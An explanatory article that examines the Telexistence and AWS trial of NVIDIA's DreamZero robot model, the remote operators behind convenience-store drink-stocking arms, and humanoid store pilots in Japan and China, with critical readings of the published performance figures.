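# The Telexistence and Amazon Web Services trial of AI for convenience-store robots

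## What was tested, and who did what

In 2026 the Tokyo robot maker Telexistence and scientists at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, tested a new kind of control program for convenience-store robots. The program, DreamZero, comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which published it in February 2026. It predicts what a robot's cameras will show over the next moments and produces arm movements to match. Telexistence's robots already run on programs that turn camera images directly into movements, and the company wanted to know whether DreamZero would do the work better.

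The team trained DreamZero further on data from a simulator and on recordings of people steering a Telexistence robot, then measured the results on AWS servers. According to AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, published in September, the best version succeeded at a block-picking task in the simulator 45% of the time. When the team trained on recordings from the physical robot instead, success in the simulator fell to zero.

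Genki Sano, Telexistence's chief technology officer, says the work gave a clear reading of "where DreamZero helps", but neither number shows whether it helps more than the company's existing programs, which is what the company wanted to know. The team scored only versions of DreamZero in the simulator, and the write-up gives no score for the existing programs on the same tasks.

### How a robot gets its movements

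Suppose a robot at a shop counter has to pick up a bottle of tea and put it in a bag. It has motors at its joints and three cameras, one on its head and one at each wrist. A program, which roboticists call a policy, has to turn the latest images and joint positions into the next short movement, then repeat the process once the arm has moved. Engineers can write a policy by hand, with rules for finding the bottle and closing the gripper, but they soon need many rules because bottles come in many shapes and tip over, and plastic bags hang in different ways.

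Telexistence trains its policies on examples. In teleoperation, a remote operator watches through the robot's cameras and steers it to bag a bottle, while a computer records the camera video and joint positions. Each recording is called a demonstration, or episode. In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to reproduce the movements in many demonstrations. The training software gives the policy a moment from a recording, compares the resulting movement with the operator's, and adjusts the policy's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the policy should reach sensibly for a bottle that stands a little to the left of any in the recordings. It will also reproduce any bad habits of the operators that the recordings contain.

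Telexistence's current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, such as "put the tea in the bag", directly to movements. DreamZero is a world action model. It takes in the same kind of information, but computes both the next movements and the images that the cameras should record while the arm carries them out. For the tea instruction, those images would show the gripper closing round the neck of the bottle, the bottle leaving the counter and the mouth of the bag coming closer.

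AWS argues that predicting video should help because a policy can handle new situations only as far as it can anticipate the consequences of its own movements, and VLAs have no explicit way to do this. This is plausible, but VLAs copy the movements of people who knew what would happen next, and the policy may pick up some of that foresight without predicting any video. Generating video also takes a lot of computing, and a robot at a counter has to wait for the result. Only a side-by-side test on the same tasks could show whether the predictions help enough to justify the extra computing and delay.

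DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, and training a model of that size from scratch would be a large project in itself. The team instead used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular robot or task, in this case Telexistence's own robot, the TX-G2. The most suitable version of DreamZero to start from had been trained on another maker's robot, the AgiBot G1, which has different joints and cameras, so the team had to adapt the model to a new robot body, or embodiment, as well as teach it shop work.

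A simulator is a program that calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it would move. Engineers can use it to test a policy many times without real spills. More importantly, they can run a closed-loop test, in which each movement changes the images that the policy receives next, as it would in a shop. The simulator in this trial covered picking coloured blocks but not the work at the till. For the bottle, the team could only compare the movements that DreamZero produced with those that operators had recorded, and a policy that does well in that comparison could still knock the bottle over.

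### From remote presence to autonomous robots

Telexistence had human operators controlling its robots long before it had much use for recordings of their work. The company began in January 2017 with Susumu Tachi, now an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, as chairman, and is named after a term he introduced in 1980. Its early announcements defined telexistence as a person in effect being somewhere other than where they are, and acting freely there. The operator receives what the distant robot's cameras, microphones and touch sensors pick up, and controls its body.

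In the summer of 2018, a person in central Tokyo wearing special gloves and a head-mounted display used one of Telexistence's first robots, a humanoid called Model H, to feed sea turtles on the Ogasawara Islands, 1,000 kilometres to the south. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2019) described this in a brochure that also outlined a possible use in retail. People in foreign countries would control robots working in convenience stores, with operators in enough time zones to keep the shops open around the clock.

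In August 2022, Telexistence and the FamilyMart chain began to put robot arms into 300 shops to restock drinks, as The Star's *Robot arms are replacing shelf stockers in Japan's convenience stores* (2022) reported. The arms relied "almost completely" on an AI system, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Telexistence to install AI re-stocking robots in 300 convenience stores across Japan*. Remote operators handled mishaps that the software could not, such as a bottle that had rolled over inside the shelf. To automate those rescues too, Telexistence later joined with Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general-purpose robot models, to train vision-language-action models (VLAs) on the operators' recordings. In September 2025, it agreed with Seven-Eleven Japan to develop Astra, a VLA-driven humanoid that Telexistence (2025) hopes to have in stores in 2029.

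When Telexistence joined Inception, NVIDIA's support programme for startups, it already planned to apply machine learning to the data from its robots and their remote operators. By 2026 it had years of such data, robots in shops and one working type of policy, so a rival type from NVIDIA was an obvious thing to try.

### The fellowship and the division of work

Telexistence got the chance to run the trial through the Physical AI Fellowship, which supports companies rather than individuals. "Physical AI" is the industry's name for AI that controls machines. MassRobotics, a nonprofit robotics hub in Boston, launched the programme with AWS and NVIDIA in September 2025 and promised the chosen startups one-on-one work with AWS scientists and engineers (MassRobotics, 2025). On 12 March 2026 it named nine companies to the second round, including Telexistence (MassRobotics, 2026). The others included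 a Greek maker of laser-weeding equipment and a Montreal firm that turns human touch into data for robots, according to The Robot Report's *MassRobotics, NVIDIA, and AWS announce second Physical AI Fellowship cohort* (2026). Telexistence (2026) called itself the first and only Japanese fellow.

Telexistence provided the robot, the recordings of its operators and the shop tasks, and posed the question for the trial. AWS provided servers and scientists from its Generative AI Innovation Center, a group that builds AI projects with customers. The scientists worked with Telexistence on every stage, from converting the data and filtering out bad recordings to fine-tuning and testing. The fine-tuning ran on a single AWS server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and the simulator ran on a second type of server. MassRobotics lists $200,000 in AWS credits among the benefits of the fellowship, along with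 access to its own workshops and introductions to customers and investors.

NVIDIA's main contributions to the trial were DreamZero and the chips in the AWS servers. The fellowship also gives startups NVIDIA's robotics software, training courses and discounts. NVIDIA has an interest in how DreamZero performs on other companies' robots because its next general-purpose robot model, GR00T N2, which it previewed at its GTC conference, builds on the DreamZero research.

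AWS also has a stake, because it rents out the servers that a model of this size needs, and it ends its write-up by inviting readers to bring their own projects to the Innovation Center. All the figures come from the partners' internal testing, which is a reason to read the more cheerful passages with caution. But the write-up also reports a success rate of zero and identifies the mismatches between robot and simulator that the team blamed for it.

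### From March to November

The partners timed the project to a live demonstration at the Robotics Summit & Expo in Boston, which opened on 27 May, eleven weeks after MassRobotics named the companies. *A guide to Day 1 of the 2026 Robotics Summit & Expo* (Wessling, 2026) listed Telexistence in a late-afternoon session where all nine fellows would present their work. MassRobotics (2026) later included Telexistence among the companies that the fellowship had highlighted at the event. Neither source shows whether DreamZero controlled anything on the day.

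On 10 June Telexistence held a showing of its own. Robot Today's *Teleexistence reveals humanoid's success in autonomous convenience store bagging* (2026) is a short trade notice that gives no success rate. Its English title attributes the bagging to VLAs and DreamZero together. The Japanese title beneath it is more cautious. It says the humanoid "takes on" bagging, and it lists the VLA-based autonomous movement and the results of the DreamZero work separately, as two things Telexistence made public. On that reading, a VLA may well have done the bagging, so the notice doesn't prove that DreamZero can.

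The AWS write-up, which included the measurements, came out in September. It reached a wider readership on 12 November, when HRD America, a trade magazine for personnel managers, ran an article by Stephen Owens.

### Whose robots, and where the model ran

The robots are Telexistence's, and its machines work in shops that belong to Japanese chains. One of these chains, FamilyMart, plans to install the drink-stocking robots in every branch in Japan from 2027 (Master Blaster, 2026, *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*). Readers could easily take the headline of Owens (2026), *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots*, to mean that Amazon has fitted out robots in its own shops, but the article describes Amazon's role correctly: "Amazon supplied the computing and the expertise." The words "human-trained" are fair, since Telexistence trains its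 policies on recordings of operators.

A second misunderstanding is harder to avoid because it starts in the AWS write-up, which can give the impression that the model already runs robots in stores. The write-up opens with an imagined scene in a Tokyo convenience store, where a robot scans the shopping, bags it and restocks the shelves. It credits this scene to a world model running on AWS and adds that it is "what Telexistence is doing right now". But it later lists "Evaluation without an edge deployment" among the project's difficulties. DreamZero was too large for an edge deployment, which would mean running it on a computer in or near the robot, so it had to run in the cloud. Some of the real tasks also had no simulator, so the team devised a set of indirect tests.

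Those tests took two main forms. In the simulator, DreamZero controlled a virtual robot. For the till work, the team fed it recorded video and compared the movements it predicted with the operator's, without moving a robot. This differs greatly from work at a real counter, where a grip that closes two centimetres short of a bottle may knock it over, and the next image will then show it lying on its side. In the comparison with recordings, the next image still shows the bottle in the operator's grip, because it comes from the recording. AWS concedes that one can learn only a limited amount from such tests about how the model would behave when in control. Sano said the company needed to measure DreamZero "on real and simulated data", which is accurate if "real data" means recordings from a real robot.

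Both passages in the write-up have some basis. Telexistence has more than 300 robots with Japanese chains and is developing humanoids to scan and bag items in live stores. But AWS says Telexistence's existing robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). The write-up's opening scene combines the store robots with the model run on servers, a combination that the published tests never tried at a live counter.

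## What store robots do today and when people take over

The Telexistence robots that work in shops today restock drinks and don't scan or bag anything. In a Japanese convenience store, staff fill the drinks display from a chilled room behind it. A robot arm in this room moves bottles and cans from a stock shelf to the display, day and night. This is easier than bagging, because the shelves stay where they are and a bottle is stiffer than a plastic bag, but the arm still needs a person's help from time to time.

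### How the robot fills a shelf

NVIDIA described the procedure in an August 2022 blog post about the first large rollout. The arm runs along a track, and its cameras scan the display shelf by shelf while one program detects drinks that are running low. The software uses a database of past sales to decide which gap to fill first. If green tea sells quickly at lunchtime, the arm can refill it before a soda that rarely sells.

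A second program recognises the drinks and works out which shelf each one belongs on. A third tracks the arm's movement to help it pick up a bottle and set it down between two others without knocking them over. A fourth checks for drinks that have toppled or fallen off the shelf.

Telexistence built the 2022 arm's software from separate programs with narrow jobs rather than a single vision-language-action model (VLA). It trained them partly on more than 80,000 artificial images so that they would recognise drinks in any colour or lighting. Unlike DreamZero, these programs could run on a small computer inside the robot.

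According to SCMP's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*, the arm gets stuck when it misjudges where a drink should go, a bottle topples, or it finds an item in the wrong place. A remote operator then puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover the bottle, while the shop's staff can keep working.

Genki Sano says in Microsoft's *Telexistence Deploys AI and Remote-Controlled Robots in 300 Convenience Stores, Utilizing Azure* (2025) that remote operation makes it possible to complete 100% of the restocking. That figure covers the arm and the operator together, so it doesn't show how often the arm succeeds without the operator.

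The operators work in an office building in Manila's financial district. About 60 of them monitor the robots around the clock for Astro Robotics, according to an October 2025 report by the news site Rest of World. They earn far less than shop workers in Japan. When they take over a robot, Telexistence also gets recordings it can use to train its models.

### Model-T, TX SCARA and TX GHOST

Telexistence's store robots have had three names. The first robot, Model-T, was a humanoid that a person controlled remotely. FamilyMart began testing it in Tokyo in August 2020. Master Blaster suspects the public would have liked the current robots better if the company had kept its "giant cat-man design".

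TX SCARA is the arm on a track. Engineers use "SCARA" for an arm that swings from side to side and moves its gripper up and down. It went into service in November 2021, nine months before the rollout to 300 FamilyMart shops began. FamilyMart planned to finish that rollout by the end of March 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan's FamilyMart deploys robots to ease staffing crunch* (2022), citing the business newspaper Nikkei. In March 2025, Microsoft put the number of shops with a TX SCARA at about 300. Rest of World's figure of more than 300 includes shops of a rival chain, Lawson, so FamilyMart alone may have fallen short of its target.

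TX GHOST does the same job as TX SCARA. Telexistence was using the name TX GHOST by September 2025 and has also announced a pilot of the robot at selected 7-Eleven shops in Tokyo. FamilyMart will install this model from January 2027. The announcements don't explain how it differs from TX SCARA, so reliability figures for the older arm may not hold for the newer one.

### What the 4% could mean

NVIDIA wrote in an August 2022 post that TX SCARA does more than 98% of restocking automatically. Three years later, Rest of World reported that the Manila operators step in "about 4% of the time", according to Slashdot's summary, *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*.

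The share of work that needs a person seems to have doubled, but this doesn't show that the robots have become worse. NVIDIA's figure dates from the start of the mass rollout, when far fewer shops had a robot, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. "Of the time" could refer to drinks, restocking jobs or hours, and the difference is large enough to determine whether the business is viable.

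If 300 shops each restock 1,000 drinks a day and operators have to step in for 4% of them, they step in 12,000 times a day. One operator watches up to 50 robots, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, another retelling of the report, so six operators on duty could watch all 300. Each of the six posts would then handle 2,000 interventions in 24 hours, or one about every 43 seconds. In that time an operator would have to put on the headset, find the bottle, stand it up and hand back control.

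The result depends heavily on what the 4% measures. The table uses the same 300 robots and six operators, and assumes that the robots run all day with problems spread evenly throughout. The batch of ten drinks is only an example.

| If 4% of these need help | Help needed across 300 robots | Load on an operator who watches 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Single drinks | 12,000 rescues a day | One rescue every 43 seconds |
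| Batches of ten drinks | 1,200 rescues a day | One rescue about every 7 minutes |
| Hours of operation | 12 robots in human hands at any moment | Two robots at once, all day long |

Holistic News describes the machines as working "completely autonomously for 96 percent of the time", which fits the last reading. Taken literally, this can't be right if one person really looks after 50 robots, because two of the 50 would need that person at any given time. The first reading also looks doubtful. If a rescue takes two minutes, which is a guess, 12,000 rescues a day would take 400 hours, or about 17 people working around the clock.

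Astro Robotics might have barely enough people for that. Ignoring days off, 60 employees split into three eight-hour shifts would put 20 on duty at a time, each watching 15 robots. But then almost everyone in the office would be wearing a headset almost all the time, whereas Rest of World describes people who monitor robots and "occasionally" put on a headset when one drops a can.

An operator who spends half of each hour on two-minute rescues can handle 15 an hour, or 360 over 24 hours if colleagues cover the other shifts. At 1,000 drinks each, the 50 robots would place 50,000 drinks in that time, so only about 0.7% of drinks could need help. Most likely, then, the 4% refers to something bigger than a single drink, or the shops restock far fewer than 1,000 drinks a day. The second explanation is quite possible, because NVIDIA's figure of more than 1,000 is for a busy shop, not an average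 one.

None of these accounts defines the percentage. Telexistence could clarify it by reporting, from its own records, how many drinks the robots placed, how often an operator took over, and how long each takeover lasted. The same figures could also be used to measure how much human work any new control program saves.

### The FamilyMart rollout

On 19 November 2026 Telexistence and FamilyMart announced that TX GHOST would go into shops across Japan from January 2027. FamilyMart's press office told a Japanese news site on 24 November that the robots would go in stages to "shops that want it" (J-CAST ニュース, *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で*, 2026). Master Blaster interpreted the plans more broadly, as covering every branch in the country.

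FamilyMart has about 16,500 shops, according to Adnkronos' *FamilyMart to Introduce New Cash Register to Cut Staff Burden* (2026). If every shop had one robot and each operator still watched 50 robots, about 330 operators would have to be on duty at any hour, more than five times the whole Manila workforce that Rest of World described. A rollout on that scale would depend on the robots needing less help as they gain experience, which Telexistence expects.

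The companies' main selling point is a promised cut of about 70% in the time staff spend restocking drinks. FamilyMart's press office explained the figure this way to J-CAST ニュース. The subtitle of Telexistence's *AIロボット「TX GHOST」を全国のファミリーマート店舗へ2027年1月から本格導入開始* (2026) promises to cut about 70% of "work" per shop per day, which readers could mistake for 70% of everything the staff do.

The saving is much smaller as a share of all the work in a shop. In 2022 Nikkei reported that the robots would help cut a branch's workload by about 20%. If that 20% covered all the work of restocking drinks, saving 70% of it would cut the staff's total work by about 14%. This is a rough estimate from a four-year-old forecast, but it is a better guide to the overall saving than the 70% figure.

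#### Who fills the robot's shelf

The arm takes drinks from a stock shelf that people have to fill. Readers in Japan objected to this as soon as the news came out in November. One wrote, in Master Blaster's translation, "That's called doing the same work twice." Another demanded that the automation start with opening the cardboard boxes. Master Blaster also questioned FamilyMart's plan, asking why a person who has to fill a shelf anyway shouldn't fill the fridge instead.

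Telexistence says that in shops without a robot, staff restock drinks in two steps. They put the delivery on stock shelves, then restock the display from there while they check what has sold. So staff already handle many of the drinks twice, and the robot takes over the second step. It would save much less work in a shop where staff carry most bottles straight from the box to the display.

Some of the 70% saving may come from better stock-keeping rather than from the arm. Telexistence sells the arm with a digital stock shelf, the Smart Shelf. Staff scan the first bottle of each product as they put it on the shelf, and the system then tracks where each product is and how many are left. It also calculates how many of each drink staff should add. The published figure doesn't separate the shelf's effect from the arm's.

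FamilyMart measured the 70% saving in pilot shops. Telexistence's release doesn't give the number of shops or explain how FamilyMart timed the work, and it's unclear whether the figure allows for the time staff spend on a stopped robot. One commenter who had worked with the robot wrote that it "bugs out a lot" and that each time someone has to use an iPad or make a phone call. The same worker found the rails on the floor dangerous and complained of having to put a set number of items in specific spots. The complaint about placing items may apply to an older version, since Telexistence says that staff can mix products on the Smart Shelf.

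Many of the comments are about how slow the arm is. At its maximum of about 1,800 drinks a day, it places one every 48 seconds. A person is far quicker, but the arm works all night, and as Master Blaster points out, it only has to keep up with the customers. During a rush, people may empty a shelf faster than the arm can refill it, which is presumably one reason the software prioritizes the best-selling drinks.

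A commenter who owns two FamilyMart franchises thought that installation costs 1.2 million yen and wrote that most shops make less than 100,000 yen a month in net profit. If both numbers are right, a robot would cost such a shop at least a year's profit. Neither number is confirmed, and Telexistence's release doesn't include a price. Comments that one writer picked from social media can't show what most franchise owners think, though the owners' opinion will matter a good deal if only shops that want a robot get one.

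The robot's value to an owner depends largely on whether the saved time reduces the wage bill. A shop with one person on duty at night still needs that person even if the robot restocks the drinks. Telexistence suggests that staff spend the time on customers and the sales floor, which may improve the shop but doesn't by itself lower its running costs.

### Humanoids in the shop

Shops rely on a robot arm to restock drinks in their daily business. Most robots that deal with customers or handle the whole range of goods have not got past a pilot, in which a shop tests the robot during normal business to see if it is worth having, or a staged demonstration, in which the maker chooses the tasks and the audience.

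#### Astra and the C1

Judging by the partners' announcement, Astra, the humanoid that Telexistence is developing with Seven-Eleven Japan, has not reached the pilot stage. In September 2025 Telexistence listed three tasks to do before the target date of 2029: identify which shop jobs are suitable for automation, develop the hardware, and collect large sets of recordings to train the model. The first task means that the partners had not yet decided what Astra should do. Seven-Eleven contributes a chain of more than 20,000 shops where they can work this out. The bagging humanoid that Telexistence showed in June 2026 was also at the demonstration stage.

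CP AI Robotics, a competitor that operates mainly in Thailand, demonstrated its C1 shop robot at a retail trade event in Tokyo in October 2026. The C1 restocks shelves, packs bags and speaks more than 20 languages, and the company wants to begin full-scale deployment in Japanese convenience stores as early as 2027, according to News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores*. That would be two years before Astra, but a trade-show demonstration doesn't establish how well the robot would work in a shop. The company's representative, Weidong Sun, said that the company doesn't aim for shops without staff.

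#### AgiBot's 24 hours in Shanghai

The most ambitious public test so far took place in Shanghai, where six G2 humanoids worked in a convenience store that was open for business for 24 hours from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026. AgiBot, which makes both the G2 and the G1, broadcast the event live and presented it as a probation period that each robot would pass or fail.

The robots completed 1,730 tasks. This is the company's own count, as 孙 and 游 (2026), in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, make clear. An enthusiastic article on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), breaks the total down:

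| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 |
| Restocking and shelf patrols | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving breakfast | 126 |

Greetings, which require no gripping, make up almost 40% of the total. The other 1,047 tasks come to about nine an hour for each of the remaining five robots. That rate may reflect a lack of customers at three in the morning as much as a lack of speed. A bigger problem is that AgiBot counted completed tasks but not attempts, so nobody can work out a success rate from the total.

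Four of the six robots passed, while the shelf robot and the cleaning robot failed. The shelf robot lacked initiative and couldn't keep up with sales, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). A more sceptical article, 凤凰网's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), explains that it waited for an order when it came to a gap. This contradicts a report from the first day, 紫牛新闻's *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？* (2026), in which the robot noticed gaps and began to fill them without a reminder. It may sometimes have done so, but the final verdict counts for more because AgiBot had no reason to make its own robot look worse.

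The cleaning robot mistook the wood grain of a table for a coffee stain and wiped it repeatedly. When it found the bin full during the night, it left the shop to look for another. It also mistook a customer's food for rubbish and threw it away, according to the enthusiastic article, or nearly did, according to the sceptical one. Even the successful robots made mistakes. The one at the hot-food counter tore the skin of a steamed bun and dropped a corn cob, and the coffee robot failed to update order statuses at a busy time.

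It is unclear how much people helped the robots during AgiBot's 24-hour test. The robots had to work without human demonstrations or manual adjustment on the spot, according to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026), which adds that many demonstrations in the industry still rely on engineers who can take over at any time. But AgiBot had technical experts present as "mentors". TechSpot notes that the report of the event doesn't specify whether the machines needed human assistance, maintenance or breaks for charging. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) points out that the livestream doesn't prove that each robot can work without help.

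Ren Guanghui, a vice-president of AgiBot's research centre, said the team is still exploring automatic battery changes and regular night work, in 人民網日本語版's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026). So people may well have changed or charged the batteries during the 24 hours.

The event was a staged demonstration in a real shop. Ordinary customers came in, and invited testers made the robots' work harder by asking for the sugar-free one of two nearly identical colas, mixing up the chewing gum and blocking the aisle. This was a harder test than a laboratory one and a fair way to find weaknesses. But the company ran it for only one day, with its own experts close by, so it doesn't show that a shop owner could rely on the robots for a month.

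Ren told the newspaper Securities Times and other media that early problems included failed orders and robots getting in each other's way, and he declined to give a date for large-scale use, according to the Securities Times article that 东方财富网 republished. The robots would first have to cope with a long list of rare mishaps and adapt to a new shop from only a few examples, and remote maintenance would have to become cheap enough to make commercial sense. The same article describes a well-known chain's earlier, failed attempt to leave a robot in charge of sales at night. The robot kept dropping and smashing cold glass bottles, which were wet with condensation in summer, and couldn't reliably pick up goods in awkward packaging.

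#### One robot, one shop

In June 2026, *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) described a plan for a humanoid robot called Xiao Gai to run a 24-hour pop-up shop by itself. The robot would stock the shelves, fetch the goods and take payment in a portable capsule on the Hung Hom waterfront. Its maker, the Beijing company Galbot, predicted that the novelty would bring up to 40% more people to the area.

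A capsule avoids some of the difficulties of the Shanghai shop because the maker can choose the goods and arrange the shelves to suit the robot, and there are no staff to bump into. Even with "no human employees" on site, someone has to deliver the stock and repair the machine, and people could still be watching from a distance. Landymore's article reports expectations but gives no figures on sales, breakdowns or remote help. On that evidence, the Hong Kong shop is a pilot and partly an attraction.

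By November, Galbot had expanded its capsules to more than 200 sites in over 50 Chinese cities, according to the sceptical article on 凤凰网. That many sites suggests a commercial service, but it is little evidence of how well the robots work.

At a FamilyMart in Beijing, a Galbot G1 robot greets customers, fetches hot food and works the till. One customer waited a full minute for a corn cob. The basic G1 costs 699,900 yuan, which the article compares with the lowest monthly wage it found for FamilyMart staff in Beijing, 4,500 yuan. At that wage, the robot costs as much as a worker does for almost 13 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since a robot could in theory work three shifts a day. Even then, it would take more than four years to earn back its price, not counting repairs or remote help, and only if it did as much work per shift as a person.

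## How remote operators' work becomes training data

The trial team used 692 demonstrations, in which a person steered a Telexistence robot through a cashier's tasks, to teach DreamZero to work at a till. The team concentrated on picking up bottles, and AWS counts 1,395 bottle picks in the recordings. Each recording goes through several steps before the training software can use it, and a mistake at any step can cause the robot to learn the wrong thing.

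### From the operator's hands to a file

When Telexistence's drink-stocking arm fails, operators control it with a VR headset and joysticks. AWS doesn't describe the controls for the TX-G2, but they may resemble those of the TeleAvatar, a commercial two-armed robot with cameras in the same three positions. According to *Gaze Prompts* (2026), the TeleAvatar's operator holds a controller in each hand and wears a headset that shows a 3D view from the robot's head. Software converts the position and angle of each controller into movements of the robot's arms and grippers, so the robot reaches forward when the operator does.

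The head camera covers the whole counter, but the robot's arm can block its view just as the gripper closes. The wrist cameras show the last few centimetres of the gripper's approach. On the TeleAvatar, each of the three cameras takes 30 images a second, so a 20-second bottle pick produces 1,800 images.

The computer also stores the robot's joint positions throughout. The policy uses them to determine where the arms are, and the positions that follow show what the operator did next. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often can't feel the object they are handling, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate well.

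Each demonstration also needs a written instruction, so that the policy can connect words with movements. AWS doesn't give the wording used for the till, but "pick up the bottle" would work for the bottle picks. A whole cashier episode also contains other movements, so someone has to mark where each sub-task starts and ends. The 692 episodes average about two bottle picks each. AWS doesn't define what counts as a pick, so some of these may be second attempts after a failed grip.

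Sub-task labels can also help a robot track its progress through a longer job. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained a model to predict the next sub-task in words and then the movements for it. One version with weaker training on the words kept predicting "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so, and the robot got no further.

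The last step is to convert the files to NVIDIA's GEAR format, the only one DreamZero reads. The trial's recordings from the real robot were in version 3.0 of LeRobot, an open-source data format from the AI company Hugging Face, and its simulator data was in version 2.1. The converter has to handle both layouts, because version 2.1 keeps each episode in separate files while version 3.0 packs many episodes together.

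The converter also resizes the three camera streams to a consistent resolution and must keep every image matched to the right joint positions. Mistakes here are easy to miss. If a converter swaps the two wrist cameras, the files may still load and training may still run, but the policy will learn to associate each wrist camera's images with the wrong arm.

### What the training software tries to achieve

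In its simplest form, imitation learning looks for the policy that makes this number as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i, l_i) - a_i \right\rVert^2$$

Here $o_i$ is the camera images and joint positions at one moment in a recording, $l_i$ is the written instruction, and $a_i$ is the short sequence of movements the operator made next, which roboticists call an action chunk. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces its own chunk, $\pi_\theta(o_i, l_i)$. The number is the squared difference between the two chunks, averaged over all $N$ moments in the recordings.

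Minimizing the squared difference works badly when there are two good ways to do something. If half the operators reach round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy gets the smallest average error by steering straight into it. Many newer policies therefore learn a range of likely movements and pick one. The model that Kareer and colleagues used does this by starting with random numbers and refining them over several passes into one plausible chunk of movements.

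Both versions of the objective measure resemblance to the operator, not whether the bottle ends up in the bag. A chunk that differs from the operator's by a centimetre receives the same penalty whether it misses the bottle or only takes a slightly longer route.

### Why small errors grow

When a policy controls a robot, the images it receives result from its own movements, not an operator's. If the gripper stops a centimetre too far to the left, where operators rarely put it, the training data contains few images like the one the policy now receives, and its next movement is likely to be worse. The next image is then even less like the training data, and the arm drifts further off course.

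In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University calculated how much mistakes can compound when a policy imitates an expert. If the policy gets a fraction ε of its decisions wrong while it stays on the expert's path, and a task takes T decisions, the chance that it makes at least one mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, it never returns to that path after its first mistake and gets up to T decisions wrong, so the average number of mistakes per attempt can reach T × Tε, or T²ε.

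If a policy makes one wrong decision in a thousand, a task of 100 decisions can lead to ten mistakes per attempt in the worst case. A policy that recovered from each mistake at once would average only 0.1. Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the mistakes. Real tasks usually produce fewer mistakes than the worst case, but the way mistakes accumulate explains why a policy can match the recordings closely and still fail at a counter.

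In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy called DAgger. The policy controls the machine, an expert supplies the right movement for each situation it gets into, and engineers add these examples to the training set and train again. If the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further error, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to T instead of its square. With a robot arm, it is often easier for an operator to take over when something goes wrong and steer the arm back than to supply the right movement for every situation. The recording then starts in the kind of situation that ordinary demonstrations leave out.

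### Rescues as lessons

Telexistence's operators make recordings of this kind whenever they take over an arm to fix a mishap in a shop. In the 2025 partnership with Physical Intelligence, Telexistence provides its store robots and the operators' recordings, Physical Intelligence trains models to recover from errors, and Telexistence installs the finished models on its robots. In its Japanese announcement, Telexistence describes the possible mishaps as practically infinite in variety, which is a good reason to teach recovery by example instead of writing a rule for each case.

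The partners plan to repeat the process by adding operators' new recordings to the training set, returning the retrained model to the shops, and recording more rescues when it fails. They will probably need to do this because the existing rescues start from accidents that the arm's current software caused, and a new model will cause different ones. A rescue also begins after the bottle has fallen, so it shows the robot how to stand a bottle up but not how to avoid knocking it over.

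The partners promised more details as the work progressed. In a later notice about a government prize for startups, Telexistence said it was "accelerating the implementation" of recovery policies with Physical Intelligence and others, but it gave no success rate. The most useful figure would be the share of fallen bottles that the robots now pick up without an operator.

### How much of the training comes from people

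Owens writes that most of what Telexistence's robots have learned came from people. This is true of the till work in the trial, since an operator made every movement in the 692 recordings. The human share of DreamZero's training as a whole is harder to estimate. NVIDIA had already trained the model on other data, and AWS gives the number of cashier episodes but not their length. AWS also doesn't say whether a person or a script moved the virtual arm in the simulator data.

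In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), a comparable project, two operators worked four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations. Their 64 hours of work produced 24 hours of recordings, and the rest of the time went on preparation, resetting the scene and breaks. At the same pace, a rough estimate for Telexistence's 692 cashier episodes is 74 hours of work, or a little over nine working days for one person. Episodes with two bottle picks and other till work may well have taken longer.

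This dataset is small by current standards. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) describes a model trained on 10,000 hours of recordings from real robots, 6,000 of them from the developers' own machines. The AI Robot Association, whose leadership includes Telexistence, plans to collect 100,000 hours with at least 35 robots, according to a project summary from Japan's economy ministry. At the pace of the operators in *Zetta-RSR*, collecting that much would take about 267,000 hours of work, or more than 130 years for one person working full-time.

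Robot makers therefore have a strong reason to look for other sources of training data, each with its own gaps:

| Source | What a robot can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled recordings | Movements that suit this robot, seen through its own cameras | Scale, because every hour takes a robot and at least one person |
| First-person video of people at work | How hands deal with many objects in many places | The robot's joint positions and gripper movements |
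| Internet video | How objects look and move | Any direct record of movements, and often a useful camera angle |
| Simulation | Movements and their results, in large numbers | Accurate friction, contact and soft materials |
| A robot's own practice | What happens after its own mistakes | A reliable judge of success, and often someone to reset the scene |

### Can recordings of human hands do the job?

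People can record themselves doing a task much faster than they can record a robot doing it by remote control. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), one hour of a person's work produced either 38 remote-controlled demonstrations or 214 videos of someone doing the task by hand, partly because the remote-controlled recordings took two people.

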